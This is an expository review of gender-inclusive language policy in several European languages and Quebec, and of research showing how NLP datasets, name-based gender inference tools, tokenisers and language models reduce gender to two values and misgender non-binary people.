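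The evidence on reading difficulty is largely official opinion. The Gouvernement du Québec (2025) reports its language office's view that shortened double forms, such as *les conseiller.ère.s* ("the advisers"), make running text less readable and less accessible. In March 2021 Germany's association of blind and partially sighted people advised against stars, colons, underscores and capital letters inside words. Its advice deserves weight because its members use screen readers, but it doesn't measure how much harder the texts become. The Canadian radio station CKOM reported that Benoît Melançon, an emeritus professor of French literature in Montreal, said Quebec's government had offered little proof that inclusive language causes confusion. Lardelli and Gromann leave readability to future research, which they say should include blind users, people with dyslexia and language learners.

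Much of this dispute concerns groups, for which *das Personal* ("the staff") or *Studierende* ("students") is often good enough. A text about one non-binary person is harder to neutralise because it may refer to that person dozens of times, and repeating the name each time soon becomes clumsy. But the writer can ask the person which forms to use, and then doesn't need a standard that suits everybody.

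### How journalists wrote about Demi Lovato

News reports on the American singer Demi Lovato show how writers refer to a person they know is non-binary. Lovato came out in an English Twitter post and asked to be referred to as "they". Lardelli and Gromann collected 41 German-language and 48 Italian-language online articles about the post. They recorded whether each article misgendered Lovato and how it handled "they", nouns and, in Italian, the adjective "proud" from the post.

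| | German (41 articles) | Italian (48 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Misgendered Lovato throughout | 19.5% | 50% |
| Misgendered Lovato in places | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| Did not misgender Lovato | 51.2% | 29.2% |

These journalists were all reporting on Lovato's coming-out, so they must have known Lovato's gender. Lardelli and Gromann suggest that the Italian figure is higher partly because debates on inclusive Italian still focus on women, while German-speaking countries have a longer tradition of gender-fair writing.

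Grammar may also contribute, because Italian requires more gendered words than German and so gives writers more chances to make mistakes. If a writer gets each gendered word wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, an article with 10 such words has a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake, and an article with 20 has a 64% chance. But such mistakes would mostly produce articles that are wrong in places, and these were less common in Italian than in German. The gap comes from articles that misgendered Lovato throughout, which suggests that many Italian writers never tried to avoid misgendering or didn't know how.

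Writers who did try mostly used existing words. In German, 38.9% of the solutions for "they" repeated the name, and half kept the English pronoun, with or without an explanation. *Xier* made up 1.4%, which is consistent with a single use. Italian writers most often left "they" untranslated (37.5%) or translated it literally as *loro* (29.2%), which normally refers to several people. An Italian comedian later mocked Lovato's pronoun by treating it as plural.

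For nouns, German writers chose neutral words in about two thirds of cases and the gender star in 16.2%. Italian writers mostly used neutral nouns or nouns with the same form for men and women, such as *cantante* ("singer"). But a noun like *cantante* eventually needs an article or an adjective, and those have gender. Italian writers tried to translate the adjective "proud" in only 15 texts. They replaced it with an adverb in seven, used an asterisk in six and a schwa in two.

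The study covers one celebrity whom the public had long known as a woman, so habit may explain some of the mistakes. News sites also reuse one another's text, so the 89 articles may represent fewer than 89 separate decisions about wording. Still, studies of Spanish, Polish and Croatian translations of television series and films also found frequent misgendering of non-binary characters. Text by professional writers is therefore an unreliable standard of correctness for software.

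### What language authorities and governments allow

The Swedish Academy added the coined neutral pronoun *hen* to its word list in 2015, and the Dutch Language Union has acknowledged the neutral pronouns *hen* and *die* since 2022. In both languages, a neutral pronoun solves most of the problem of referring to non-binary people. Authorities have been more reluctant to accept neutral forms in languages where word endings mark a person's gender.

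In October 2020 the RAE listed the Spanish pronoun *elle* in an online observatory of words that were missing from its dictionary but had raised questions. According to the entry, the pronoun was for people who identify with neither traditional gender and was not widely used (ensegundos.do, 2020). The academy removed the entry within days, citing the confusion it had caused. That December it told a Twitter user that the inclusive *-e* was alien to Spanish morphology and unnecessary, because the masculine already served the purpose (ensegundos.do, 2020).

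In February 2024, the Royal Spanish Academy (RAE) welcomed the advice against the endings *@*, *-x* and *-e* in the Spanish parliament's new guidelines. But it objected to many of the guidelines' neutral substitutes, such as *las personas usuarias* for *los usuarios* ("users"), and defended the masculine as inclusive in many contexts. RAE argues that equality between women and men advances through laws and education, not artificial changes to grammar. It does accept new feminine job titles if they follow the rules of Spanish word formation, according to its *Informe de la Real Academia Española sobre el lenguaje inclusivo*.

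The argument for the inclusive masculine applies to groups and people of unknown gender, so it doesn't help a doctor who accepts neither *médico* nor *médica*. But the academy's rulings don't bind private speakers, and the 2024 note says people may express themselves however they choose.

The Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, a council that Germany, Austria, Switzerland and several smaller regions support jointly, sets the German spelling rules for schools and public administration. In July 2023 it decided not to recommend adding the star, underscore or colon to the rules, and it confirmed this in December. Its *Pressemitteilung vom 15.12.2023* (2023) says that gender-fair texts should be factually correct, easy to understand, suitable for reading aloud and legally unambiguous, and should not make written German harder to learn. As far as possible, they should also be suitable for automatic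 translation, since several of the member countries and regions have more than one language. The council regards usage as still changing and continues to monitor it. As of October 2025 the official rules still made no provision for the star or underscore, and they don't bind fiction, as the Deutscher Kulturrat's *Vielfalt in der Sprache schützen und fördern* (2025) points out.

The council is reluctant partly for grammatical reasons. The Austrian education ministry's (BMB) guide for teachers, *Anpassungen im Regelwerk der deutschen Rechtschreibung*, gives *der\*die Präsident\*in* as an example of an unsolved problem, because both the article and the noun need a sign. The ministry also rejects the slashed plural *Ärzt/-innen* ("doctors") because *Ärzt*, the part before the slash, is not a German word. The starred form *Ärzt\*innen* has the same problem. Discussing the similar *Kolleg\*innen*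 ("colleagues"), Lobin (2023) asks whether it is a badly formed abbreviation of the masculine and feminine or a feminine noun that the star makes generic, in which case the word for non-binary colleagues is still a feminine noun.

Several German governments have banned the signs, whereas the council only left them out of its rules. *Verfassungswidrige Anweisung zur Diskriminierung* (Lembke 2026) surveys these bans. Saxony barred the signs from schools in 2021, and Schleswig-Holstein told teachers that year to mark them as errors. Bavaria's ban covers authorities, schools and universities. The federal finance ministry followed in 2024, and the education ministry and the culture commissioner in 2025. At the end of 2023, seven other states, including Berlin and Lower Saxony, expressly allowed the signs in schools.

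German law also requires public bodies to address people correctly, and it recognises four entries for a person's gender: male, female, *divers* and a blank. Lembke argues that public bodies cannot meet this duty if the only permitted forms are pairs such as *Schülerinnen und Schüler* ("female and male pupils"). An association of university equality officers commissioned this legal opinion, which openly opposes the bans. No court ruling supports its conclusion that the bans are unconstitutional, since Lembke knew of no penalties under them and therefore of no lawsuits against them. The argument is strongest where a ban makes correct address impossible. An office that may still write *Guten Tag Alex Weber* can often avoid misgendering Alex without a gender star.

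France has barred inclusive spellings from ministry texts since 2017 and from schools since 2021, and the city of Buenos Aires banned *-e*, *-x* and *-@* from its schools in 2022. Quebec was more explicit about non-binary forms when it changed the language policy for its administration on 24 September 2025. Under the Gouvernement du Québec's *Aide-mémoire modifications à la politique linguistique de l'État* (2025), state bodies may not use new words that are neither masculine nor feminine, such as *iel*, *froeur* and *celleux*. They also may not use shortened double forms such as *conseiller(-ère)* in running text, but may use them in tables. The policy applies to new documents and does not affect non-binary people's right to an X as a gender marker. CKOM reported that the government planned similar rules for schools, universities and health care.

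CTV News reported that the rules also prohibit neutralising nouns, but the government's own guidance recommends neutral terms such as *la population du Québec*. Quebec thus permits indirect non-binary language but bars most direct forms. The province's language office advises against the new words partly because of adjective agreement, which *iel* does not solve. The French-language style guide of the Canadian Press, a news agency, similarly encourages neutral wording but advises against *iel*, according to iNFOnews. Melançon told reporters that inclusive language was in an "exploratory phase" and that the government should wait to see which forms survive.

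The Quebec policy exempts the signature blocks of state employees. A non-binary civil servant can therefore put *iel* under their emails, but colleagues who write about them on the ministry's behalf have to find another word.

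## How data, labels and models reduce gender to two values

An accepted neutral pronoun such as Swedish *hen* is of little use to a non-binary person if the software that writes about them records everyone as male or female. Developers can reduce gender to two values when they collect text, label the people in it, program a system to recognise pronouns, or choose the tests it has to pass.

### Text and labels

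One cause is a shortage of suitable text. In *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (2022), Devinney, Björklund and Björklund describe this problem in their earlier study of news articles. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field that builds software for human language.) They had created a category for people who were neither men nor women, but the articles hardly mentioned non-binary people, so the category mostly contained mixed groups and they had to collect different text. Cao and Daumé found in 2020 that many publications did not allow gender-inclusive language or had only recently begun to. Bans such as Quebec's could similarly limit gender-inclusive language in official French.

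Text rarely states a person's gender, so researchers use a proxy, which is visible evidence that stands in for it. Of the 176 papers on gender bias in NLP that Devinney and colleagues read, 52 used pronouns as a proxy, 46 used lists of gendered words, 35 used word pairs such as "king" and "queen", and 29 used first names, with some using several. Word pairs represent only two genders, and some lists also tie gender to the body. One list that several papers share includes "uterus" and "testosterone" among words treated as gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), who removed stereotypes from the numerical representations of words, deliberately kept the analogy "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", which doesn't fit a trans man with ovarian cancer.

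In a language with gendered endings, software can choose a word's ending directly from such a label. An Italian mailing program will greet somebody named Andrea with *Caro Andrea* ("Dear Andrea") if it has stored "male", and with *Cara Andrea* if it has stored "female". The more formal greeting *Gentile Andrea* suits anyone, but the program will use it only if its developers chose it for everybody or added a third label, such as "unknown".

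### Guessing gender from a name

Many databases contain names but no genders, and several companies sell tools that infer gender from names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, explain how most of these tools work. The tool starts from a reference list, such as the names of American babies, and calculates the share of people with each name who are women. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool estimates a 77% probability that a new Leslie is a woman. Many users then label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for the other 23%. American birth statistics record no babies as non-binary, so a tool built on them cannot identify anyone as non-binary.

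Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 social science authors and compared how they described their gender with the guesses of four tools. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall and for every non-binary person. The article gives the number of non-binary respondents as 139 in one place and 150 in another. With either number, these errors added less than one percentage point to the overall error rate, so a tool can look accurate overall even if it misgenders every non-binary person.

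The tool also misgendered 57% of the 97 transgender respondents, mostly because it had no category for non-binary people, who made up 92% of those it got wrong. These figures imply an error rate of about 10% for the other transgender respondents.

Newer evaluations often leave non-binary people out. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three tools on 11,999 marathon runners, taking the first 1,000 women and the first 1,000 men from most marathons. Without nationality data, the tools failed on 4.8% to 8.7% of runners. The best tool, NamSor, failed on 0.4% of Europeans but 12.8% of Asians, partly because different Chinese names look the same in Latin letters. Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore (2023), in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, used a survey of American academics as one of their tests and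 dropped the fewer than 1% of respondents who had chosen "Other identity" or "Prefer not to say". Neither evaluation can be used to measure how often a tool misgenders non-binary people.

Users can discard uncertain guesses. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's guesses made with at least 90% confidence, the error among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of all runners with a wrong label or none rose to 21.7%. This filter probably removes non-binary people more often than others, because neutral names are harder to classify. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name chose a neutral one. Non-binary people with clearly gendered names would still get a wrong label.

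*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) adds a "neutral" label for names. This label describes the name Alex better, but it doesn't show whether a person is non-binary. Most people called Alex are not, while the activist Jeffrey Marsh, who has a typically masculine first name, is. If a program treats "neutral" as "unknown", it can at least use the Italian salutation *Gentile*, which doesn't mark gender.

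### Annotators and fixed lists of pronouns

People who label data by hand also make guesses about gender. To train a coreference system, developers need texts in which somebody has marked which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Cao and Daumé tested how much such annotators rely on gender. They built a dataset called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun) from Wikipedia passages that each contain a pronoun and two names, and asked paid crowdworkers which person the pronoun referred to. Then they hid clues to gender by making four kinds of change:

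1. "He" and "she" became "they", "xey" or "ze".
2. Names became an initial and a random surname, so Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt became M. Booth.
3. Gendered nouns became neutral, for example "sibling" for "sister".
4. Titles such as "Mrs." disappeared.

In one set of trials, the researchers started from the original text and hid one kind of gender clue at a time. In the other, they hid all the clues, restored the pronouns, and then restored one other kind of clue at a time. The second set helps separate the effect of gender from that of sentence structure, which also helps readers and can't be hidden by any of these changes.

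Making the pronouns neutral significantly lowered the annotators' accuracy. Names were the next most useful clue. Gendered nouns and titles made no significant difference, though only 49% of the passages had such a noun and 3% a title. Once the pronouns were neutral, hiding the other clues had almost no further effect. Five coreference systems were less accurate than the annotators but showed a similar pattern, and their scores fell sharply without "he" and "she".

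Cao and Daumé conclude that annotators and systems both rely heavily on gender, including stereotypes. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop, since readers who have never seen "xey" or who read "they" as plural may also make more mistakes. Relying on gender usually works. In a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt and her brother Lyndon, for example, "she" is almost certainly Rebekah. But it fails for people whose pronoun doesn't match what readers expect from their name, and a system trained on the annotators' answers would learn those mistakes too.

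Cao and Daumé built a second dataset, GICoref, from 95 documents in which such people are common: Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. They ran the same five systems on it and counted how many of the pronouns each one detected, whether or not it linked them to the right person.

| Pronoun | Share of pronouns in GICoref | Share the systems detected |
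|---|---|---|
| he | 27% | at least 95% |
| she | 20% | at least 95% |
| they | 35% | about 90% on average |
| neopronouns | 18% | about 13% on average |

Two of the systems never detected a neopronoun. On average, the systems failed to detect about a fifth of the pronouns in the collection, most of them neopronouns, and so could not link them.

The overall scores were also low. Cao and Daumé used F1, which combines precision (the share of a system's links that are right) with recall (the share of the right links that it makes). The best system reached an F1 of about 34%, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 24%. Another system that scored 34% reaches 60% on a standard test. Some of that gap comes from other differences between fan fiction and the standard test. The detection rates are better evidence of the effect of gender because they compare pronouns within one collection.

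These results are from 2020 and cover systems released between 2010 and 2017. Researchers have since made other tests that go beyond "he" and "she". Devinney and colleagues mention a Swedish test by Hansson and colleagues (2021) that includes *hen*. The *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) covers "they" and neopronouns and combines several measures of a language model's performance into one score. Large language models have no fixed list of pronouns and break unfamiliar words into smaller tokens, so they can process "xey", though they may still handle it badly.

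### Gender in sixteen language models

Language models can also reduce gender to two values without being given a list of labels. At the University of Oxford, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) tested 16 openly available models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, for *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. The models had between 60 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each prompt mentioned one of ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female, as in "The person who has testosterone is". The researchers calculated the probability each model gave to seven continuations: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit", a term from Indigenous North American communities.

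In every case, the most likely of the seven terms was "a man" or "a woman". That alone is weak evidence of a problem, because most people with typically male characteristics are men, and "a man" is a far more common phrase than "genderqueer". Hafner and colleagues therefore added a baseline of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". For one model, T5-3B, the other five gender terms were all consistently less probable than the median noun, even though the nouns produced ungrammatical sentences such as "The person who has testosterone is windscreen". For Mixtral, a larger and newer model, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Rarity probably still explains part of the result, because a model may have to build a rare word from several tokens, and each extra token lowers the probability of the whole word.

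To compare models of different sizes, the researchers gave each a score based on differences such as

log P("a man" | "The person who has testosterone is") − log P("nonbinary" | "The person who has testosterone is").

A positive score means the model favours the conventional pairings of sex and gender. All 16 scores were positive, from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Models from different families also differ in their training text, but within each family the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

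Another comparison kept the continuation the same and changed the characteristic, which removes the effect of a word's overall frequency. "A man" generally became more probable after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones, more consistently in larger models. The other five terms followed no consistent pattern in the larger models. In a separate test of 110 illnesses, the models associated transgender and non-binary terms more with mental than with physical illness, an association that could mislead a medical application.

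All the prompts were in English. The newest models date from 2024, and Hafner and colleagues tested them without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The audit also measures associations rather than misgendering. A model that strongly associates testosterone with men might still use the right pronouns for someone who has stated them.

### Tests with two genders, and how common they are

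A test that has only two gender values can hide binarisation. For example, if a test measures bias as the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after the name of an occupation, a model that gives each of them 0.5 and "they" zero gets a perfect score. Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, argues that many such measures treat the relation between genders as symmetrical and zero-sum, so adding a third label wouldn't be enough to fix them.

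Tests of this kind also work poorly when translated. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a test that compares "He was timid" with "She was timid". In Finnish, both sentences become *Hän oli arka*, so there is nothing to compare. In Spanish or Polish, the two sentences remain distinct, but the test still covers only two genders.

Several reviews have counted how often research treats gender as binary. Cao and Daumé randomly sampled about 150 papers that mention gender from the main archive of NLP research. Of the 84 papers on sociological gender that they could code on this point, 92.8% treated gender as binary. Of the 27 papers where the distinction between linguistic and sociological gender applied, only three (11.1%) made it.

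Stańczak and Augenstein (2021) reviewed 304 papers in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* and list treating gender as binary as the first of four main limitations of the research, though they don't give the percentage of papers that do so. The second limitation is that most of the work covers English or a few other widely studied languages. Devinney and colleagues counted the papers that treat gender as binary in an older batch and in a batch from 2020 and 2021. The largest recent count is in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), for which Ghosh and Wilson reviewed ten years of research on AI bias and found 151 papers that deal with gender.

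| Review | Papers | Treated gender as binary |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | 84 on sociological gender | 92.8% |
| Devinney and colleagues, older batch | 126 on gender bias | 93.6% |
| Devinney and colleagues, 2020–2021 | 50 on gender bias | 82% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 on gender bias | 91.4% |

The two batches suggest some improvement, but Devinney and colleagues collected them in different ways. More than half of the nine inclusive papers in the later batch also had trouble applying their broader definition of gender. Ghosh and Wilson pool a decade of papers, so their figure can't show a trend. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* reports a lower share of inclusive studies in multilingual work, where 17% included non-binary identities and 67.9% represented only men and women.

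Researchers seem to acknowledge more often that treating gender as binary is a limitation, though it is less clear that they have changed how they measure it. About a fifth of the older papers that Devinney and colleagues read acknowledged that gender is not binary but used binary methods anyway, and about a third of the later ones did. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, 114 of the 138 papers that treated gender as binary named this as a limitation.

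### The case for two labels and the replies

Most defences of binary labels are practical, and one of them is sample size. Non-binary people made up about 0.7% of the respondents in Lockhart and colleagues' survey. A study of 1,000 similar people would include about seven, too few for a useful estimate of anything that varies among them. That justifies not publishing a separate estimate, but it doesn't justify labelling the seven as men or women. Researchers can leave them unlabelled and report how many there were, or deliberately look for more, as Cao and Daumé did for GICoref.

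A related defence of automated guessing is that researchers can't ask millions of people, some of them dead, how they identify. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, call guessing unavoidable in large historical studies of publishing, though they concede that it reinforces the binary and that asking people is better. Van Buskirk and colleagues argue that such guesses can reveal problems such as the underrepresentation of women in academic hiring. Gautam and colleagues reply that a tool's error in a new population is unknown until somebody asks the people in it how they identify, and that readers shouldn't take results seriously without that check.

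Lockhart and colleagues take a position in between. They advise researchers to refuse name-based guessing where it isn't justified, to prefer estimates for groups over labels for individuals, and to use names to study how others perceive someone. For example, a study of whether employers reject applicants with feminine names should use the gender that employers infer, not the applicants' identity. This defence of name-based guessing is weaker for software that addresses individuals. An estimate of the share of women that is off by one percentage point may still reveal a gap in hiring, but a letter that greets Andrea with the wrong title misgenders Andrea.

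Other researchers keep two labels so that they can compare their results with existing data. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that models assign to workers in stories with American employment statistics, which have two categories. Dayanık and Padó (2021) assumed binary gender "to be compatible with existing datasets" and added that they were not rejecting non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues answer that assuming binary gender is a rejection whatever the motive, and that each binary dataset is used to justify the next. Researchers can record a third category and still compare their results with official figures, because they can leave that category out of the comparison. They can't recover it later if they never recorded it.

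Privacy is a more serious concern. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit (CDT, 2024), warns that people have long misused demographic data against vulnerable groups and that handling such data responsibly matters as much as measuring well. CDT doesn't defend binary labels, but its warning applies to non-binary people. If a company publishes staff numbers by department and gender, a department's only non-binary employee may be easy to identify. The company can merge small departments or withhold small numbers, and can also make the gender question optional. Recording that employee as a woman would hide them, but it would create a false record that other software may use to choose pronouns and endings. Storing only the forms a person accepts avoids a gender label, but a stored request for the French pronoun *iel* can reveal almost as much and needs the same protection.

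## How language models choose pronouns and endings

A stored request for *iel* helps only if the model then writes *iel* whenever it refers to that person. In tests, language models have usually been much worse at this with neopronouns than with "he" and "she", partly because neopronouns are rare in their training text.

### Few examples and strong patterns

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) counted the documents that contain each English pronoun in three large text collections. These include C4, used to train the model T5, and the Pile, used to train GPT-J.

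| Word | C4 | The Pile | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 552.7 million | 161.9 million | 15.8 million |
| she | 348.0 million | 68.0 million | 5.5 million |
| they | 769.3 million | 180.4 million | 13.5 million |
| xe | 2.5 million | 133,400 | 2,300 |
| co | 172.0 million | 27.7 million | 1.3 million |

"He" appears in about 220 times as many documents as "xe" in C4, and in nearly 7,000 times as many in OpenWebText. Even these counts overstate how often people use neopronouns. One of the top documents for "co", which has a high count, was an advertisement listing towns in Colorado, abbreviated CO. The top documents for "they" used it as a plural, so its high count is weak evidence of how often it refers to one person.

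In languages with gendered endings, agreement makes masculine and feminine forms even more probable. German writers almost always follow *die Tierärztin* ("the vet", a woman) with *sie* ("she"), so the article and the noun both make *sie* more probable. Coined pronouns have no comparable support, because the nouns that go with them are rare too. One wrong word can also lead to several more. If a model starts a French text about Camille with *il*, the masculine *content* ("pleased") becomes more probable than *contente* or *content·e*.

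Coined endings probably have a further disadvantage, because a neopronoun has only a few forms while the Italian schwa can attach to thousands of nouns and adjectives. Many of those combinations may never occur in the training text, so the model has to add the ending to words that appear there only in the masculine and feminine. Its accuracy depends partly on how its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits those words.

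### Pronouns in fragments

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and looks for the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text. It merges them into a new token and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain in pieces. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, list the results for English pronouns, including these:

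| Subject | Object | Possessive | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | him + self |
| she | her | her | her + self |
| xe | x + em | x + ir | x + ir + self |
| f + ae | fa + er | fa + er | fa + ers + elf |

The forms of "he" and "she" take 1.20 tokens on average and those of the neopronouns 1.87. To write "xem", a model has to produce two tokens in a row:

P("xem" | text) = P("x" | text) × P("em" | text, "x").

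Both pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so most of what the model has learned about them has nothing to do with pronouns.

Ovalle and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test text stated a person's pronouns and then left a gap for one, and they checked which pronoun the model gave the highest probability. The smallest model was right for 96.8% of the texts with "he", 71.6% of those with "she" and 0.7% of those with "xe". None of the larger models exceeded 0.3% for "xe".

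Two more tests checked whether the models treated "xe" as a pronoun. In one, the smallest model had to choose between forms of the same pronoun, such as "xe" and "xem". It chose the wrong form in 78.6% of cases, compared with 8.3% for "he". In the other, it had to choose between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version with a word like "the" or "those" before the pronoun. It chose the ungrammatical version in 85% of cases for "xe" and 23.9% for "he". Misgendering was more common for pronouns with more grammatical errors, but this correlation doesn't show that the splitting causes either problem.

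The researchers therefore changed the tokens. Their remedy, pronoun tokenisation parity, adds each form of "xe" to the vocabulary as a whole word. A new token has no useful embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model), so the model needs more training. Ovalle and colleagues took 462,345 biographies from Wikipedia and replaced between 10% and 50% of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They then trained either all of the model's parameters or only the embeddings. Training only the embeddings assumes that the model already has the grammar of English pronouns and just needs to connect the new words to it. With 10% of the pronouns replaced, the smallest model gave these percentages of correct pronouns:

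| Version of the model | he | she | xe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| Usual tokens, all parameters trained | 89.6 | 86.1 | 14.5 |
| Whole-word tokens, all parameters trained | 94.8 | 83.5 | 37.8 |
| Usual tokens, only embeddings trained | 86.5 | 72.9 | 16.8 |
| Whole-word tokens, only embeddings trained | 85.0 | 72.2 | 53.6 |

The second and third rows differ only in their tokens, so comparing them gives good evidence that splitting causes part of the misgendering, at least in a model this small. Whole-word tokens also reduced the errors with "the" and "those" to 27%, while training with the usual tokens left them at 89.5%. Every version still used the wrong form of "xe" at least 57% of the time.

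The highest score for "xe", 58.4%, came from training only the embeddings, with half of the pronouns replaced. But that version was right for only 77.5% of the texts with "he" and 58.2% of those with "she", so it misgendered more people who use those pronouns. Ovalle and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy for these pronouns to help the group that the model serves worst, and say that the right balance depends on the people affected. A model with 410 million parameters reached 56.2% for "xe" with whole-word tokens and all parameters trained.

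More examples didn't help much on their own. With the usual tokens and all parameters trained, the score for "xe" stayed at about 14% whether the researchers replaced 10% or 50% of the pronouns. With whole-word tokens, it fell from 37.8% at 10% replacement to 26.7% at 50%. The training texts were biographies with the pronouns swapped, and a model might learn more from text by and about people who use "xe".

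The remedy also covers only the pronouns that developers list. Ovalle and colleagues tested it only on "xe", and developers would have to add tokens for every other set of pronouns, including any that people coin after the model's release.

### English tests with one person and with two

Hossain and colleagues used their own test, also called MISGENDERED, on models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Each text gave someone's pronouns, for example "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and the model had to fill a gap in the next sentence by choosing from 11 pronoun sets. The models were right for 75.9% of the texts with "he" or "she", 34.2% of those with "they" and 7.7% of those with neopronouns. Random guessing would have scored 9.1%.

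Scores for "they" varied widely between models. In the OPT family, the smallest model scored 21.2% and the largest 94.2%. Names also influenced the answers, even though the text had already stated the pronoun. The models got "he" right for 92.1% of people with typically male names but only 34.7% of those with typically female names. The models did best on neopronouns when the person had a unisex name, such as True or Freedom.

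Hossain and colleagues also gave the models solved examples before the question. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 64.7% on neopronouns but fell from 92.5% to 80.7% on "they". GPT-J improved with up to six examples, then got worse with more.

These texts mention only one person. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) added a second in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, which tests whether a model reuses the pronoun that a text has given for someone, even if the text mentions other people in between. They call this task pronoun fidelity. Their dataset, RUFF, has more than five million short texts about 60 occupations, with "he", "she", "they" or "xe". A typical text introduces an accountant with "her", may then describe a tired taxpayer with "their", and leaves out the pronoun when it returns to the accountant.

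When the text mentioned only the accountant, all the main models beat chance, and the best averaged 95% accuracy. Adding one sentence about somebody else lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. The two people who checked a sample of the texts were right 99.8% of the time.

The larger models did surprisingly well with "xe". Llama-2-13B reused it correctly in 96% of the texts about one person, and models that predict the next token and have at least 6.7 billion parameters handled it better than "they". Tokenisers often split "xe" too, so a larger model can copy a pronoun even when it is split. RUFF makes copying easy, because the missing pronoun always has the same grammatical form as the one in the introduction, and the first pronoun in the text is always the right answer.

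Model size helped less when there were several sentences about the other person. With five such sentences, Llama-2-70B chose the right pronoun only 37% of the time, while MosaicBERT, which is about 500 times smaller, did so 87% of the time. MosaicBERT is an encoder-only model, which uses the text on both sides of a gap. Llama, like most chatbots, is a decoder-only model, which uses only the text before the gap. Gautam and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next word makes decoder-only models more likely to repeat a recent pronoun.

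### A German test with four kinds of noun

In English, "the vet" gives no hint of which pronoun to use. A German noun usually does, so German might make pronoun fidelity easier. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested this with a German counterpart of RUFF that covers the same 60 occupations. It combines four systems of articles and nouns with four sets of pronouns, each in four grammatical cases:

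| Noun system | "The vet" | Nominative | Accusative | Genitive | Dative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *der Tierarzt* | *er* | *ihn* | *seine* | *ihm* |
| Feminine | *die Tierärztin* | *sie* | *sie* | *ihre* | *ihr* |
| De-e | *de Tierarzte* | *en* | *en* | *ense* | *em* |
| Gender star | *dier Tierarzt\*in* | *xier* | *xien* | *xiese* | *xiem* |

The genitive column contains possessives such as "his" and "her". German has no agreed rule for which neopronoun goes with which noun. A German association for gender-neutral language recommends *en*, while Lardelli and Gromann list *hen* for the De-e system.

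One item in the dataset has these three sentences:

1. *Die Tierärztin benötigte Kaffee, weil sie sehr früh aufgestanden war.* (The vet needed coffee because she had got up very early.)
2. *Dier Besitzer\*in war voll, weil xier gerade eine große Mahlzeit gegessen hatte.* (The pet's owner was full because xier had just eaten a large meal.)
3. *Die Tierärztin sagte, dass \_\_\_ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet.* (The vet said that \_\_\_ doesn't work at weekends.)

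The test program fills the gap with *er*, *sie*, *en* and *xier* in turn, which gives four versions of the text. For a decoder-only model, it scores each version by the average log probability of its *n* tokens:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

For an encoder-only model, the test hides one token at a time and scores it using the text on both sides. The version with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Here the vet's pronoun, *sie*, is correct, and *xier* would mean the model had repeated the owner's pronoun. If the two people swap forms, the vet becomes *dier Tierarzt\*in* and the correct answer is *xier*. Repeating the owner's *sie* would then misgender the vet.

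Mewes and colleagues used an average because the versions contain different numbers of tokens, and a sum would usually give a lower score to a pronoun split into several tokens. But averaging can favour such a pronoun. Suppose the version with *sie* has 30 tokens and a total of −60, and the version with *xier* has 32 tokens and a total of −62. The model gives the *sie* version a higher probability, but the averages are −2.00 and −1.94, so the *xier* version scores higher.

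The full dataset contains more than seven million texts. The researchers drew three samples of 2,880 texts for each number of sentences about the second person, from zero to five. Three German speakers filled in the pronouns for 600 texts and made no mistakes.

#### With and without a given pronoun

The first test used only the third sentence, which contains the noun but no earlier pronoun. All seven models almost always chose *er* after a masculine noun and *sie* after a feminine one. After *dier Tierarzt\*in* or *de Tierarzte* they scored close to zero, although Mewes and colleagues accepted either *en* or *xier* as correct. The only other options were *er* and *sie*, so the models must have chosen one of those nearly every time. A writer who uses the gender star to show that the vet is neither a man nor a woman would get a masculine or feminine pronoun in the next clause.

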